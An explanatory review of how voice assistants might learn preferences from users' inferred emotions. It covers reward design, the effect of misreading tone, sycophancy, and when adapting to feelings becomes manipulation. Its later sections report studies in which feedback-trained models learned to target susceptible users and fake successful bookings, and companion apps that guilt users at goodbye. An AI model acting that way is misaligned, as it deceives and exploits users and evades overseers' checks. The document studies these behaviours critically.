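With the emotion reward alone, the simulated users were happier but got what they needed less often. The researchers suggest that a reply can produce a positive emotion even when its information is invented or incomplete. Misread feelings cannot explain this result, because the simulator supplied the emotion labels and the system received them without error. An assistant could therefore become less useful by trying to improve users' feelings, even if it read those feelings perfectly.

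Combining the rewards produced the highest task success, but sentiment was only 0.010 higher than with imitation alone. The emotion reward doesn't always reduce task success. With a different language model, Phi-3.5-mini, it raised success from 47.5 to 49.8 per cent. The researchers suspect that the two models exploited the reward differently, so a developer would have to test the effect on each new model.

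#### Real people at a keyboard

The researchers also paid online workers to complete tasks by typing to LUSTER or to a basic version with no emotion modelling and neither reward. Of those who used LUSTER, 91 per cent thought it had given them all the information they needed, compared with 88 per cent for the basic version. They rated their feelings afterwards at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05. These small differences could be due to chance, because each system received only about 100 ratings and the researchers report a significant improvement only over a third, older system.

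LUSTER's behaviour changed more noticeably. It asked for clarification, which could help with the task, in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for the basic version. It also ended with a warm closing remark in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent. Such a remark may improve a user's mood, but it doesn't help find a hotel or correct a mistake.

The real users wrote much shorter messages than the simulated ones did. A spoken version of the method would need a simulator whose tone and pauses also resembled those of real users, including people who sigh for reasons unrelated to the assistant. LUSTER's results support comparing several replies to the same user, but they aren't evidence that a system could learn the same way from a real voice.

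### Rewards for sounding suitably emotional

A spoken system can instead get its reward from a judge that decides whether its reply suits the user's feelings. In *EchoChat*, an audio language model writes down what emotion it detects, what the user is probably thinking and needing, and what kind of support would be appropriate. A second language model scores each of these three steps. After rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1, the reward for the reasoning is

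R = α₁·s₁ + α₂·s₂·g₁ + α₃·s₃·g₁·g₂

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. The value of g₁ is 1 if the first score reaches a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and g₂ works the same way for the second score. A system that gets the emotion wrong receives no credit for a sensible plan based on that mistake. For example, if the weights are equal, the threshold is 0.6 and the scores are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, the reward is 0.13, although the average score is 0.73.

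This reduced the number of errors that carried over from one step to the next, but many remained. When the trained system had judged the emotion correctly, its reasoning about the user was also correct 71 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a baseline. When the reasoning was correct, the response was correct 68 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the baseline.

Another model scores the spoken reply. On a test that used recordings of professional actors, these methods raised the average response score from 8.64 to 9.26 out of 10. A language model also gave those scores, though its scores correlated fairly well with people's (0.83). The training recordings were synthetic, so the reward didn't reflect any real user's reaction. If the scoring model gave high scores to replies that most users would find patronising, the system would learn to give more of them.

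Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used human speech as the standard instead. Their system spoke each reply ten times. Software then compared the emotional character of each version with that of what a person had said at the same point in a recorded phone call, and training favoured the closest version over the most distant.

The researchers ranked several systems by how closely their delivery matched the human recordings. Training with this reward alone improved their system's average rank from 2.29 to 1.98, but combining it with rewards for content, sound quality and intelligibility worsened the rank to 3.00. The researchers suspect that the content reward encouraged safe, generic replies with less emotion.

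Neither method rewards a system for cheering the user up with a false promise, unless the judge rates such promises highly. But the system also doesn't learn whether this user wanted sympathy or just the time of the next train.

### What deployed assistants have learned from

Amazon has published several papers on how its Alexa assistant can learn from what users do. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists signs of dissatisfaction such as interrupting Alexa, telling it to stop, abandoning a conversation, using frustrated language and starting the next request with "no" or "I said", but it does not list tone of voice.

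The most informative sign is a second attempt at the same request. One user asked for the weather at Mission Beach, and Alexa replied that there were no missions near Long Beach. The user then asked for the weather in San Diego and got it. A sigh might have shown that the first answer was bad, but the new request also showed what the user wanted. Park and colleagues used more than eight million such pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings to train a model that corrects Alexa's interpretations.

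Even with such concrete behaviour, the cause of the dissatisfaction was hard to find. Annotators examined a sample of the interactions that Amazon's software had flagged and attributed 30 per cent to misheard words, 14 per cent to misunderstood requests and 25 per cent to poor responses to requests Alexa had understood. They could not determine the cause of the remaining 31 per cent. An assistant that treated every sign of dissatisfaction as criticism of its answer's content would often have learned to change the wrong thing.

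Park and colleagues therefore trained another model to select the failures that a better interpretation could fix. This raised the share of misunderstood requests among the selected failures to 39 per cent. The updated system interpreted fewer than 1 per cent of requests differently from the old one. Annotators compared the two interpretations for 2,000 of these requests. They preferred the new one in 367 cases and the old one in 196, and nearly all the rest were ties. In a live test, the share of requests flagged by the software as failures fell from 72.9 to 42.2 per cent among those whose interpretation had changed.

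*An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems* (Tulsiani, Chan and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to speech recognition. Users repeated or rephrased a request in about 15 per cent of the interactions analysed, and Amazon's models made more transcription errors on the requests that users repeated. The researchers trained a model on whole conversations, so that a later attempt could help it recognise an earlier one. It made nearly 10 per cent fewer word errors than a model trained in the usual way. A second model, which learned from the first but needed no context when in use, made about 4 per cent fewer. Both learned from users' voices, but the aim was more accurate transcription.

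Developers can also use explicit ratings. *Viola* trained one part of an Alexa system on conversations that users had rated at least 4 out of 5 or that had lasted more than 20 turns. It left out conversations of fewer than five turns, many of which also had high ratings. For conversations with the lowest rating, it had GPT-3 write alternative replies and trained another part of the system on those. This approach did not require inferring satisfaction from the voice. *Viola* later checked automatic emotion scores and found that they did not correlate with the ratings.

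#### Training on emotion in customers' voices

*Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* describes a model that Amazon trained to recognise emotion in its customers' speech. The model learned to use both the sound and the words to predict annotators' ratings of more than 1,000 hours of Alexa recordings. The researchers then compared the model's scores with the ratings that users themselves gave at the end of 6,308 conversations.

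| | Correlation with the user's rating |
|---|---|
| Model's valence scores, averaged over the conversation | 0.19 |
| Model's valence score for a single utterance | 0.07 |
| Annotators' satisfaction ratings, averaged over the conversation | 0.28 |
| Annotators' satisfaction rating for a single utterance | 0.11 |

The annotators' figures come from a smaller set of 952 conversations. The low correlations for single utterances are a reason for caution in preference learning, because a reward for individual replies would have to rely on single utterances. But the correlations may understate what a voice reveals about a particular reply, since each user gave only one rating for about 15 utterances and may have liked some replies more than others. Annotators also had difficulty judging whole conversations. Their direct estimates of the user's final rating correlated with it at only 0.22.

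The paper proposes using such estimates to improve an assistant's behaviour. However, like Ma and colleagues' experiment with three assistants, it reports only measuring satisfaction, not training an assistant to increase it. Park and colleagues do not explain how their dissatisfaction detector works, so it may have used tone. Arora and colleagues mention another deployed voice system that was trained on real conversations, but its developers used transcripts, which leave out tone, and had a language model judge the replies.

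None of these papers documents a company using vocal emotion as a reward for its assistant. That is only weak evidence that no company does so, because companies don't have to publish how they train their products.

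## What systematic misreading does to learned preferences

Suppose an assistant flags a user whenever her reaction sounds frustrated, and learns to favour the kind of reply that gets fewer flags. It will sometimes flag satisfied users and miss dissatisfied ones. If these errors are equally common across users, situations and replies, the assistant mostly needs more data, but otherwise it can learn the wrong preference however much data it has.

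### The error formula

Let p be the share of users whom a reply leaves dissatisfied. The detection rate T is the share of dissatisfied users whom the assistant flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of satisfied users whom it flags. Out of all users, it rightly flags T × p and wrongly flags F × (1 − p). Together these make

share flagged = F + (T − F) × p

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use an equivalent formula for feedback on single replies, such as clicks and likes. If T and F are the same for two replies, F cancels out when one flag rate is subtracted from the other:

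learned gap = (T − F) × true gap

An assistant that often misreads users' voices can still rank two replies correctly, as long as T is higher than F and it has enough data. If an assistant distinguished dissatisfied from satisfied users as well as listeners in the VoxAffect experiment distinguished frustrated from neutral voices, T − F would be 0.31 (0.56 − 0.25). A true gap of 20 points between the replies, such as 20 versus 40 per cent dissatisfied, would shrink to about 6 points, and the assistant would need about 12 times as many reactions to detect it as it would if it made no errors. With the rates that Luo and colleagues measured for MiMo-Audio-7B (3.1 and 2.5 per cent), it would need more than 3,000 times as many, assuming the tiny difference between those rates is real.

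Statisticians call T − F Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how this index affects learning when a language model's rewards are sometimes wrong. When the index is above 0, errors slow the learning but don't change where it ends up. At 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to produce wrong answers. They found the same turning point when they trained a small model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards.

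Moderate random error can do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a model's best average score on tests of its code was 0.892 when 5 per cent of good solutions failed and 5 per cent of bad ones passed, and 0.869 when both error rates were 30 per cent. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

Errors that arise naturally are less evenly spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a model trained on software tests that let some faulty code pass. The overall effect on new tasks stayed within a margin set in advance, but nearly half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs. These were concentrated on predictable tasks, which an average error rate would not show.

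### Two groups of users

In a hypothetical example, two equally large groups use the same assistant. Group 1 prefers brief replies as strongly as group 2 prefers detailed ones, but the assistant infers emotion from voice much more accurately for group 1.

| | T | F | Dissatisfied: brief | Dissatisfied: detailed | Flagged: brief | Flagged: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 20% | 40% | 22% | 34% |
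| Group 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 34% | 32% |
| Both | | | 30% | 30% | 28% | 33% |

Each kind of reply leaves 30 per cent of users dissatisfied, but brief replies get fewer flags overall, so the assistant learns to be brief with everyone. More data would only strengthen this preference.

The assistant has ranked the two replies correctly within each group. But T − F is 0.6 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 2, so a preference in group 1 counts six times as much as one in group 2. The assistant would rank detailed replies higher overall only if group 2 were more than six times as large as group 1.

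If T for group 2 were 0.2 instead of 0.4, it would be lower than F, and satisfied members would be flagged more often than dissatisfied ones. The group's flag rates would be 26 per cent for brief replies and 28 per cent for detailed ones. Even if the assistant learned only from this group, it would get the group's preference backwards.

Recognisers are more accurate for some groups of speakers than for others, though the measured gaps between women and men were smaller than the gap in this example. Signals can also be reversed. Of the 14 people who taught a robot by saying "yes" and "no", one spoke more loudly when the robot's moves were worse.

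### Hidden context

The assistant in the example doesn't account for which group a user belongs to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning that it affects people's feedback but the reward model doesn't receive it. A speaker's usual tone of voice or the day of the week could be hidden context.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning from pairs of answers ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit. For example, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of its users are well off and lose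 one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain ten units. Mentioning it brings an average gain of 1.2 units, but 80 per cent of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that Borda count can fail to choose an option that would beat every other one head to head.

If hidden context scatters people's judgements of every answer independently and in the same way, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average benefit. This corresponds to having the same T and F for everyone. Without such a condition, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

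A furious user sounds different from a mildly irritated one, so a voice may show how strongly a user feels, which comparisons do not. A reward based on how strongly people react would give more weight to the students who badly need the grant, but also to anyone with an expressive voice. Users who stay quiet when they are upset would lose influence.

Developers can at least look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In their dataset, some people had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless, with no label showing which was which. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 and 77 per cent when the model was trained on only one kind of judgement. Developers can treat a low figure as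 a sign that something is missing, but they can't tell from it what that is.

### Annoyance with another cause

The user who sighed may have been annoyed with the railway. To see what such cases do, suppose that a share b of users are already annoyed about something else, and that they sound just like users who dislike the reply. The assistant flags them at the rate T even when the reply satisfies them, so the false-alarm rate rises to F + b × (T − F), and

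learned gap = (1 − b) × (T − F) × true gap

If a quarter of all users are annoyed for other reasons, the gap shrinks by a quarter. The assistant needs more data but still ranks the replies correctly.

The result is worse when annoyance that the reply didn't cause tends to occur with one kind of reply. Suppose the assistant answers questions about refunds in detail and questions about train times briefly. Both kinds of reply leave 30 per cent of users dissatisfied, but half of the people asking about refunds were already annoyed because their train was cancelled. If the assistant flags 70 per cent of annoyed users (T = 0.7) and 10 per cent of the others (F = 0.1), it flags 28 per cent of reactions to brief replies and 49 per cent of reactions to detailed ones. It would learn to shorten its explanations, even though the cancelled trains caused the difference. A developer could prevent this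 by having the assistant choose at random between a brief and a detailed reply to the same kind of question, and comparing reactions to only those replies.

Bad moods can affect hired raters too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters may judge answers differently after hours of distressing material. If this shifts a fraction f of the judgements by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, and collecting more judgements does not reduce that shift. For example, if 20 per cent of judgements shift by 15 percentage points towards an answer that raters would otherwise choose half the time, they choose it 53 per cent of the time.

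Training can enlarge this small shift. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rise in preference for one answer from 50 to 53 per cent adds 0.12 to the difference in reward. Fully optimised training then multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect of raters' moods as a hypothesis to test, and nobody has yet measured it in real preference data.

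When many people share a cause of annoyance, their reactions also contain less information than the same number of independent reactions would. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters are grouped in clusters of 200, and judgements within a cluster are only weakly correlated (0.1). The 1,000 raters together provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. A rail strike could have a similar effect by annoying many of an assistant's users at once.

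Liu and colleagues checked whether users' complaints in typed conversations had causes other than a bad answer. Refusals were not a major cause, since they made up less than 3 per cent of answers and were about as common whether or not the user complained. But in one of the two collections of chats, the questions that led to complaints were lower in quality than average, so unclear questions may have caused some of the dissatisfaction.

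Praise can also mislead an assistant. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers inspected them, they found that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests. An assistant could correctly recognize such a user's pleasure, attribute it to the response that caused it, and still learn something its developer doesn't want.

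### Replies that change the voice

The share of dissatisfied users who are flagged (T) and the share of satisfied users who are flagged (F) can also depend on the reply. Suppose the assistant starts some replies with a warm apology, and people answer warmth politely even when they are dissatisfied. In another invented example, the apology lowers T from 0.7 to 0.4 but leaves F at 0.1 and the share of dissatisfied users at 40 per cent. The flag rate falls from 34 to 22 per cent although no more users are satisfied. If the apology replaced useful information and raised dissatisfaction to 60 per cent, the flag rate would be 28 per cent, which is still below 34, so training the assistant to reduce flags would favour the worse reply.

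A recogniser that treats hesitation as frustration can penalise a helpful reply. If the assistant asks for a booking number, the user may hesitate while she looks it up, and that hesitation would count against the question.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse which habits a model picks up from biased rewards. Let g be 1 if a reply has some property, such as containing an apology, and 0 if it doesn't. With light training of strength β,

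change in the share of replies with the property ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

Cov(g, r) is the covariance between the property g and the reward r across the untrained model's replies. It is positive if replies with the property get a higher reward on average. Apologies would therefore become more common whenever they reduce flags, whether or not they help. With stronger training, a few replies with very high rewards can outweigh the rest and even reverse the direction of the change.

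Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. When they had a model draft more replies and keep the one with the highest reward, it agreed with users more often on those questions and less often on the others.

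They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If they are right, this is a problem for learning from voices, since the reaction always comes from the person who asked.

The proposed correction lowers the reward for replies with the unwanted property by just enough to keep that property from becoming more common than it was before training. A developer could do the same for apologies, but someone has to suspect the property first, and software has to detect it reliably.

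### Users who know the assistant is judging their tone

People can change how they speak once they know it matters. In *Speech Command + Speech Emotion* (Aslan, Merritt and colleagues, 2025), 14 people steered two spaceships across a screen by voice. Both ships responded to words such as "red" and "left". One also changed its speed, path and emoji according to the emotion a recogniser detected in the command, and the participants knew this.

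Participants stopped speaking naturally and started to act. One said they had to speak in a forced way to get control, another described a "layer of voice acting", and a third tried a fake laugh. When someone yelled "stop", which neither ship could recognize, the emotional ship detected high activation and went faster. This bothered people more than the other ship's failure to react. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the emotional ship's dependability at −0.46 and the ordinary ship's at 1.4, though they found the emotional ship more stimulating.

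The game was short and had few players, and the researchers had invited them to try cheering or insulting the ships. It shows that people can perform for a recogniser, but not how often they would do so when asking an assistant about a train. The ships also didn't learn from the acting. If an assistant did learn from it, its error rates would change after launch. Users who feign impatience to get shorter answers would raise F, and those who keep their voices flat for privacy would lower T.

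If the reward were based on tone, some users would have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Users could do the same with tone by sounding furious about a minor fault.

Users adapt to ordinary assistants too. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied logs from a smartphone assistant. Among about 14,000 users, an unhelpful response lowered the chance of using the assistant again by up to 3.2 percentage points. The effect was largest after about a day and was no longer significant after a week. In a second sample of 5,000 users followed over six months, new users explored what the assistant could do and then either adjusted their requests to suit it or gave up.

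Users who give up on the assistant stop providing data. In the two-group example, an assistant that has learned to be brief suits group 1 better, so more members of group 2 would probably leave. The data would then favour brief replies more strongly, even if the recogniser were perfect, because the remaining users would prefer them.

### Remedies

#### Speaker baselines

Ma and colleagues recommend comparing each person's voice with their usual voice, because accents, rooms and microphones all affect the measurements. This comparison removes constant differences between speakers. For example, if group 2 mostly heard detailed replies, its high false-alarm rate would make detailed replies look bad. This comparison would correct that.

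Subtracting each group's average flag rate (28 per cent for group 1 and 33 for group 2) would not correct the original example, in which both groups heard both kinds of reply equally often, because the overall gap would still be 5 points. A developer could also rescale the results so that the gap between the two kinds of reply is the same size in each group, which would produce the correct tie. But if group 2's signal is reversed, rescaling gives the reversed preference full weight, and brief replies win by more than before.

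#### Calibration against explicit ratings

If a developer knows T and F for a group, solving the error formula for p recovers the true share of dissatisfied users:

p = (share flagged − F) / (T − F)

For group 2 this gives the correct 40 and 20 per cent, even when T is lower than F. It fails only when T equals F.

The developer can't work out T and F from flags alone. A flag rate of 34 per cent could mean that 40 per cent of users are dissatisfied, with a T of 0.4 and an F of 0.3, or that 30 per cent are, with a T of 0.9 and an F of 0.1. The developer also needs some users to say whether they were satisfied. Estimating group 2's T − F to within 0.1 would take about 175 ratings from dissatisfied members and as many from satisfied ones. Even that might not show whether the signal is reversed, because the true value is only 0.1. No single user is likely to give so many ratings, so calibrating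 to individuals is harder still. The ratings could also mislead if annoyed users are more willing to give them.

Pan and colleagues tested a more flexible correction. In three public collections of rated answers, they kept 5 per cent of the ratings correct and added errors to the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. Their method estimates both error rates for each answer, using the correct ratings as a guide. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On one collection, a reward model trained without correction scored −0.19. Assuming a single error rate for all answers raised the score to 0.10, and estimating separate rates raised it to 0.34.

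The errors were simulated, and they depended on the question and the answer. To correct for a voice that the recogniser misreads, the method would also have to account for the speaker. It assumes that T is higher than F for every answer, which rules out reversed signals.

#### Ignoring doubtful signals

An assistant could avoid learning preferences from reactions that it is likely to misread. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a less drastic approach for human judgements of answers. A language model estimates how likely each judgement is to be biased, and training adjusts for this instead of treating all judgements as equally reliable. This improved the reward model even though the detection of bias was imperfect.

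When an assistant infers emotion from voices, the reactions it can't read reliably may come mostly from the same people. If it ignored group 2 in the example, it would compare only group 1's flag rates of 22 and 34 per cent, and brief replies' lead would grow from 5 points to 12. Discarding unreliable signals protects group 2 from being misread, but it also excludes their preferences unless the assistant learns them in some other way.

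#### Asking a question

When a user sounds frustrated, the assistant could ask something like "Was that more detail than you wanted?" and learn only from the answer. If it misread the tone, the user loses a few seconds, but the assistant doesn't learn a false preference.

In *Sympatheia*, Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a voice assistant that can use a user's own description of a feeling to choose a suitable reply when the voice is ambiguous. For learning preferences, asking users about the reply is more useful than asking how they feel, because a user who says she is frustrated hasn't said what she is frustrated with.

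Asking only the users who sound frustrated still favours people whose voices are easy to read. If everyone answers honestly, a share T × p of users will complain to the assistant. In the two-group example, that is 15 per cent for brief replies and 18 per cent for detailed ones, so brief replies still draw fewer complaints, though the gap is 3 points instead of 5. Within group 2, ranking the replies by complaints now gives the correct order, even if T is only 0.2. Satisfied members of group 2 would also face needless questions three times as often as those in group 1, because their false-alarm rate is 0.3 instead of 0.1.

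The assistant could remove the remaining bias by asking a small random sample of users the same question, whatever their tone, and learning which replies people prefer from that sample alone. The answers would also show how often the recogniser is wrong for each group, and so whether its flags are worth using.

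## When adapting to inferred feelings becomes manipulation

Better emotion recognition would remove many of the errors that distort learned preferences, but it would also make manipulation easier. Suppose an assistant can tell when users are lonely, and lonely users buy more. If the company trains it to increase sales, it will learn to make offers to people when they are lonely, even though nobody at the company chose that policy. Many users who would object to this would be glad if the assistant slowed down when they sounded confused. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish manipulation from helpful adaptation.

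### Accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. A vulnerability might be a strong emotion, a social habit such as politeness, or limited attention. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, explain that on this view manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, and not only because the person may lose money. Persuasion is open, so a user who knows that an assistant is recommending a more expensive ticket can weigh its reasons, but she can't weigh an influence she doesn't know about.

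The philosopher Robert Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the state of mind it aims to produce. In his view, beliefs should fit the evidence, desires should fit what a person has reason to want, and feelings should fit the situation. Manipulators try to make someone fall short of these norms, for example by making her feel guilty when she has wronged nobody. They can do this openly, as people who sulk to get their way usually do. Shen and colleagues describe Noggle's manipulation as covert too, but under his norms it doesn't have to be, and the verdict in some of the harder cases depends on this difference.

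In Noggle's 1996 version, the norms are the ones the influencer sincerely accepts for the other person. Someone who frightens you because he honestly thinks you should be afraid is not manipulating you, even if he is wrong. This version is hard to apply to an assistant, which may have no sincere view of what its users ought to feel. The simplest fix is to use the ordinary standards by which people judge one another's beliefs and feelings.

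Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger wrote about AI systems specifically, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They consider four things:

- incentive: whether the system gains, by the measure it was trained on, from changing the user
- intent: whether it behaves as if it were pursuing that change
- covertness: whether the user is unaware of it
- harm: whether the user ends up worse off

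Their definition relies on the first three, so manipulation can be harmless or even beneficial. Intent in this sense doesn't require a mind. A developer could test for it by removing the effect and checking whether the behaviour disappears. If an assistant stopped sounding hurt at goodbyes once doing so no longer kept anyone talking, that would be good evidence that the tone's purpose was to keep people talking.

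### Four ways of responding to a voice

The accounts agree about some responses and disagree about others.

| Response | Hidden influence that exploits a vulnerability | Pushes the user below norms of good thinking | Incentive, intent and covertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down for a user who sounds confused | No | No | Unlikely, if training rewards understanding |
| Softens bad news | Seldom | Only if she misjudges the facts | Depends on the reward |
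| Offers a purchase when she sounds lonely | Yes | Often | Yes, if training rewards sales |
| Sounds hurt when she wants to leave | Partly | Yes | Yes, if training rewards time spent |

Repeating the refund rules at half the speed for a confused user is easy to judge. She may not notice the change, but it helps her decide instead of exploiting her confusion. An assistant could also slow down for the advantages of a first-class ticket and hurry through the cancellation terms. It would then be using its estimate of what she can follow to control which facts she takes in, and all three accounts would count that as manipulation.

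Softening bad news is harder to judge. The assistant could tell the user with the cancelled train that it is sorry, that the rule is frustrating and that the railway owes her nothing. This satisfies Noggle's norms if she ends up with the right belief and a little less upset, but not if the gentle tone leaves her thinking that a claim might succeed. An assistant that learns from vocal displeasure has a reason to drift towards misleading her, because a vague refusal gets fewer sighs than a clear one. An apology can likewise reduce the signs of dissatisfaction without solving anything. The user can hear that the reply is gentle, but she can't tell from listening that training selected it because it keeps people from complaining.

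The offer to a lonely user fits Susser and his co-authors' account of manipulation almost exactly. She knows that the assistant has offered her something, but not that it chose the moment based on her voice, or that people who sound like her are less likely to refuse. Telling her "You sound lonely, so I'm suggesting our companion subscription" would reveal the influence, but it might still be manipulation by Noggle's standard if it made her want something that wouldn't help. Suggesting an evening class might meet that standard, since the class could help and wanting company is a reasonable response to loneliness. Even then, Carroll and his co-authors would ask whether the assistant suggests the class because it helps or because lonely people say yes. If the assistant never makes equally useful but less profitable suggestions, the second reason is more likely.

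The accounts of manipulation differ most clearly over an assistant that sounds hurt when the user says goodbye. The user can hear the hurt, but its purpose may be hidden from her. If she recognizes the purpose, the influence is no longer hidden, yet she may still feel bad about hanging up. Noggle's account explains why this is wrong even without secrecy, because she has done nothing that calls for guilt. The assistant also doesn't need to infer anything from her voice, since the word "goodbye" is enough to trigger its response.

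### The argument from ordinary conversation

People adapt to one another's tone all the time. A nurse lowers her voice for a frightened patient, a teacher repeats a point when the class goes quiet, and a teenager waits until her father is in a good mood before asking for money. If none of this is wrong, it seems odd to object when a machine does it. An assistant that ignored tone would also be worse company and probably less useful, since it would keep explaining to someone in tears.

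The comparison with human conversation answers a blanket objection to adapting to feelings. It is a weaker defence in the case of the lonely user, because people also criticise humans who behave that way. A salesman who looks for recently widowed customers is adapting to feelings, and most people think badly of him for it. The comparison therefore supports judging an assistant by the standards we apply to people, which already distinguish the nurse from the salesman.

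The same conduct is also more worrying in an assistant than in a person. The father knows his daughter and can guess why she is being charming, but a user knows much less about what an assistant's training rewarded. A company can also compare the reactions of millions of users and keep whichever tone works best, while the daughter has only her father's reactions to learn from. Finally, she wants a particular thing that he can refuse, whereas an assistant may adjust every reply slightly towards a goal the user couldn't detect from any single reply.

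Scale and hidden incentives are not new, since companies have long given call-centre workers tested scripts and paid them commission. A defender can cite this precedent, but it is mainly a reason to examine the scripts more closely. A worker can also decide that a caller is too upset to be sold anything, whereas an assistant will do this only if it has been trained to.

### What misreading changes

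Most of the evidence on voices suggests that an assistant would often be wrong about who is lonely. The recognisers in the tests had labels for emotions such as anger and joy, but not for loneliness. An inaccurate system may still be able to manipulate people effectively.

An invented example shows how far this is true. Of 1,000 users, 100 are lonely. Lonely users accept an offer 20 per cent of the time, and the others 4 per cent. Suppose the assistant detects loneliness about as well as human listeners detected mild frustration in the VoxAffect recordings, so it flags 56 per cent of lonely users and 25 per cent of the others.

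| How the assistant chooses whom to ask | Offers | Offers to lonely users | Sales | Sales to lonely users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recognition | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Recognition with errors | 281 | 56 | 20 | 11 |
| At random | 281 | 28 | 16 | 6 |

When the assistant makes errors in detecting loneliness, it exploits about half as many lonely people as it would without them, so accuracy affects the amount of harm. But it sells just as much because it makes more offers, and it still sells more than it would by choosing users at random. Training on sales would therefore favour using the signal. The incentive disappears only when the assistant flags lonely users no more often than others. Many audio language models were close to that point when detecting mild frustration in the voice.

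An assistant that targets lonely users may make an offer to a contented user who merely sounds lonely. Whether that offer is manipulative depends on how manipulation is defined. Carroll and his co-authors look at what the system is pursuing, which is the same even when it picks the wrong person. Noggle also counts trying to make another person's thinking worse as manipulation, whether or not it succeeds. But if manipulation has to exploit an actual vulnerability, the offer is a failed attempt.

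Systematic errors make the problem worse. Parkinson's disease can make a voice sound sad whatever the speaker's mood, so an assistant that made sales offers to users who sounded sad would probably approach people with the disease more often.

An assistant may not need to recognise emotions to manipulate users. If it learns directly from which users give in, it only needs a cue that goes with giving in, such as a hesitant "well...", to find the people who have trouble refusing.

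### Experiments on systems that influence users

Each of the following experiments covers only part of the process in which a system infers a feeling from someone's voice and then uses it to influence that person.

#### Training on feedback from susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models by rewarding good feedback from users. Language models simulated the users, who wanted emotional support in some text conversations and help with a booking in others. The trained models learned to get good feedback by harmful means, such as encouraging a bad habit or pretending that a failed booking had gone through.

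Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with nearly everyone else. The cues came from the text, but a model that hears its users would have more of them.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect with spot checks. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers also tried adding safety examples to the training and using another language model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

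It is uncertain how much of this would happen with real people, who may not reward a harmful reply as readily as a simulation designed to do so. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to single out susceptible users from their feedback alone, without being told to look for them.

#### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support through chat. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among the longest conversations. A developer can therefore often tell from the text when a user is about to leave.

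The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the apps' replies to these goodbyes, 200 from each app.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 37 per cent for all 1,200 farewells, but the figure is 31 per cent with Flourish included.) The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot would suffer, pressed the user with questions or hinted at something she would miss. In 13 per cent, the chatbot used language of physical restraint or implied that she needed its permission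 to go.

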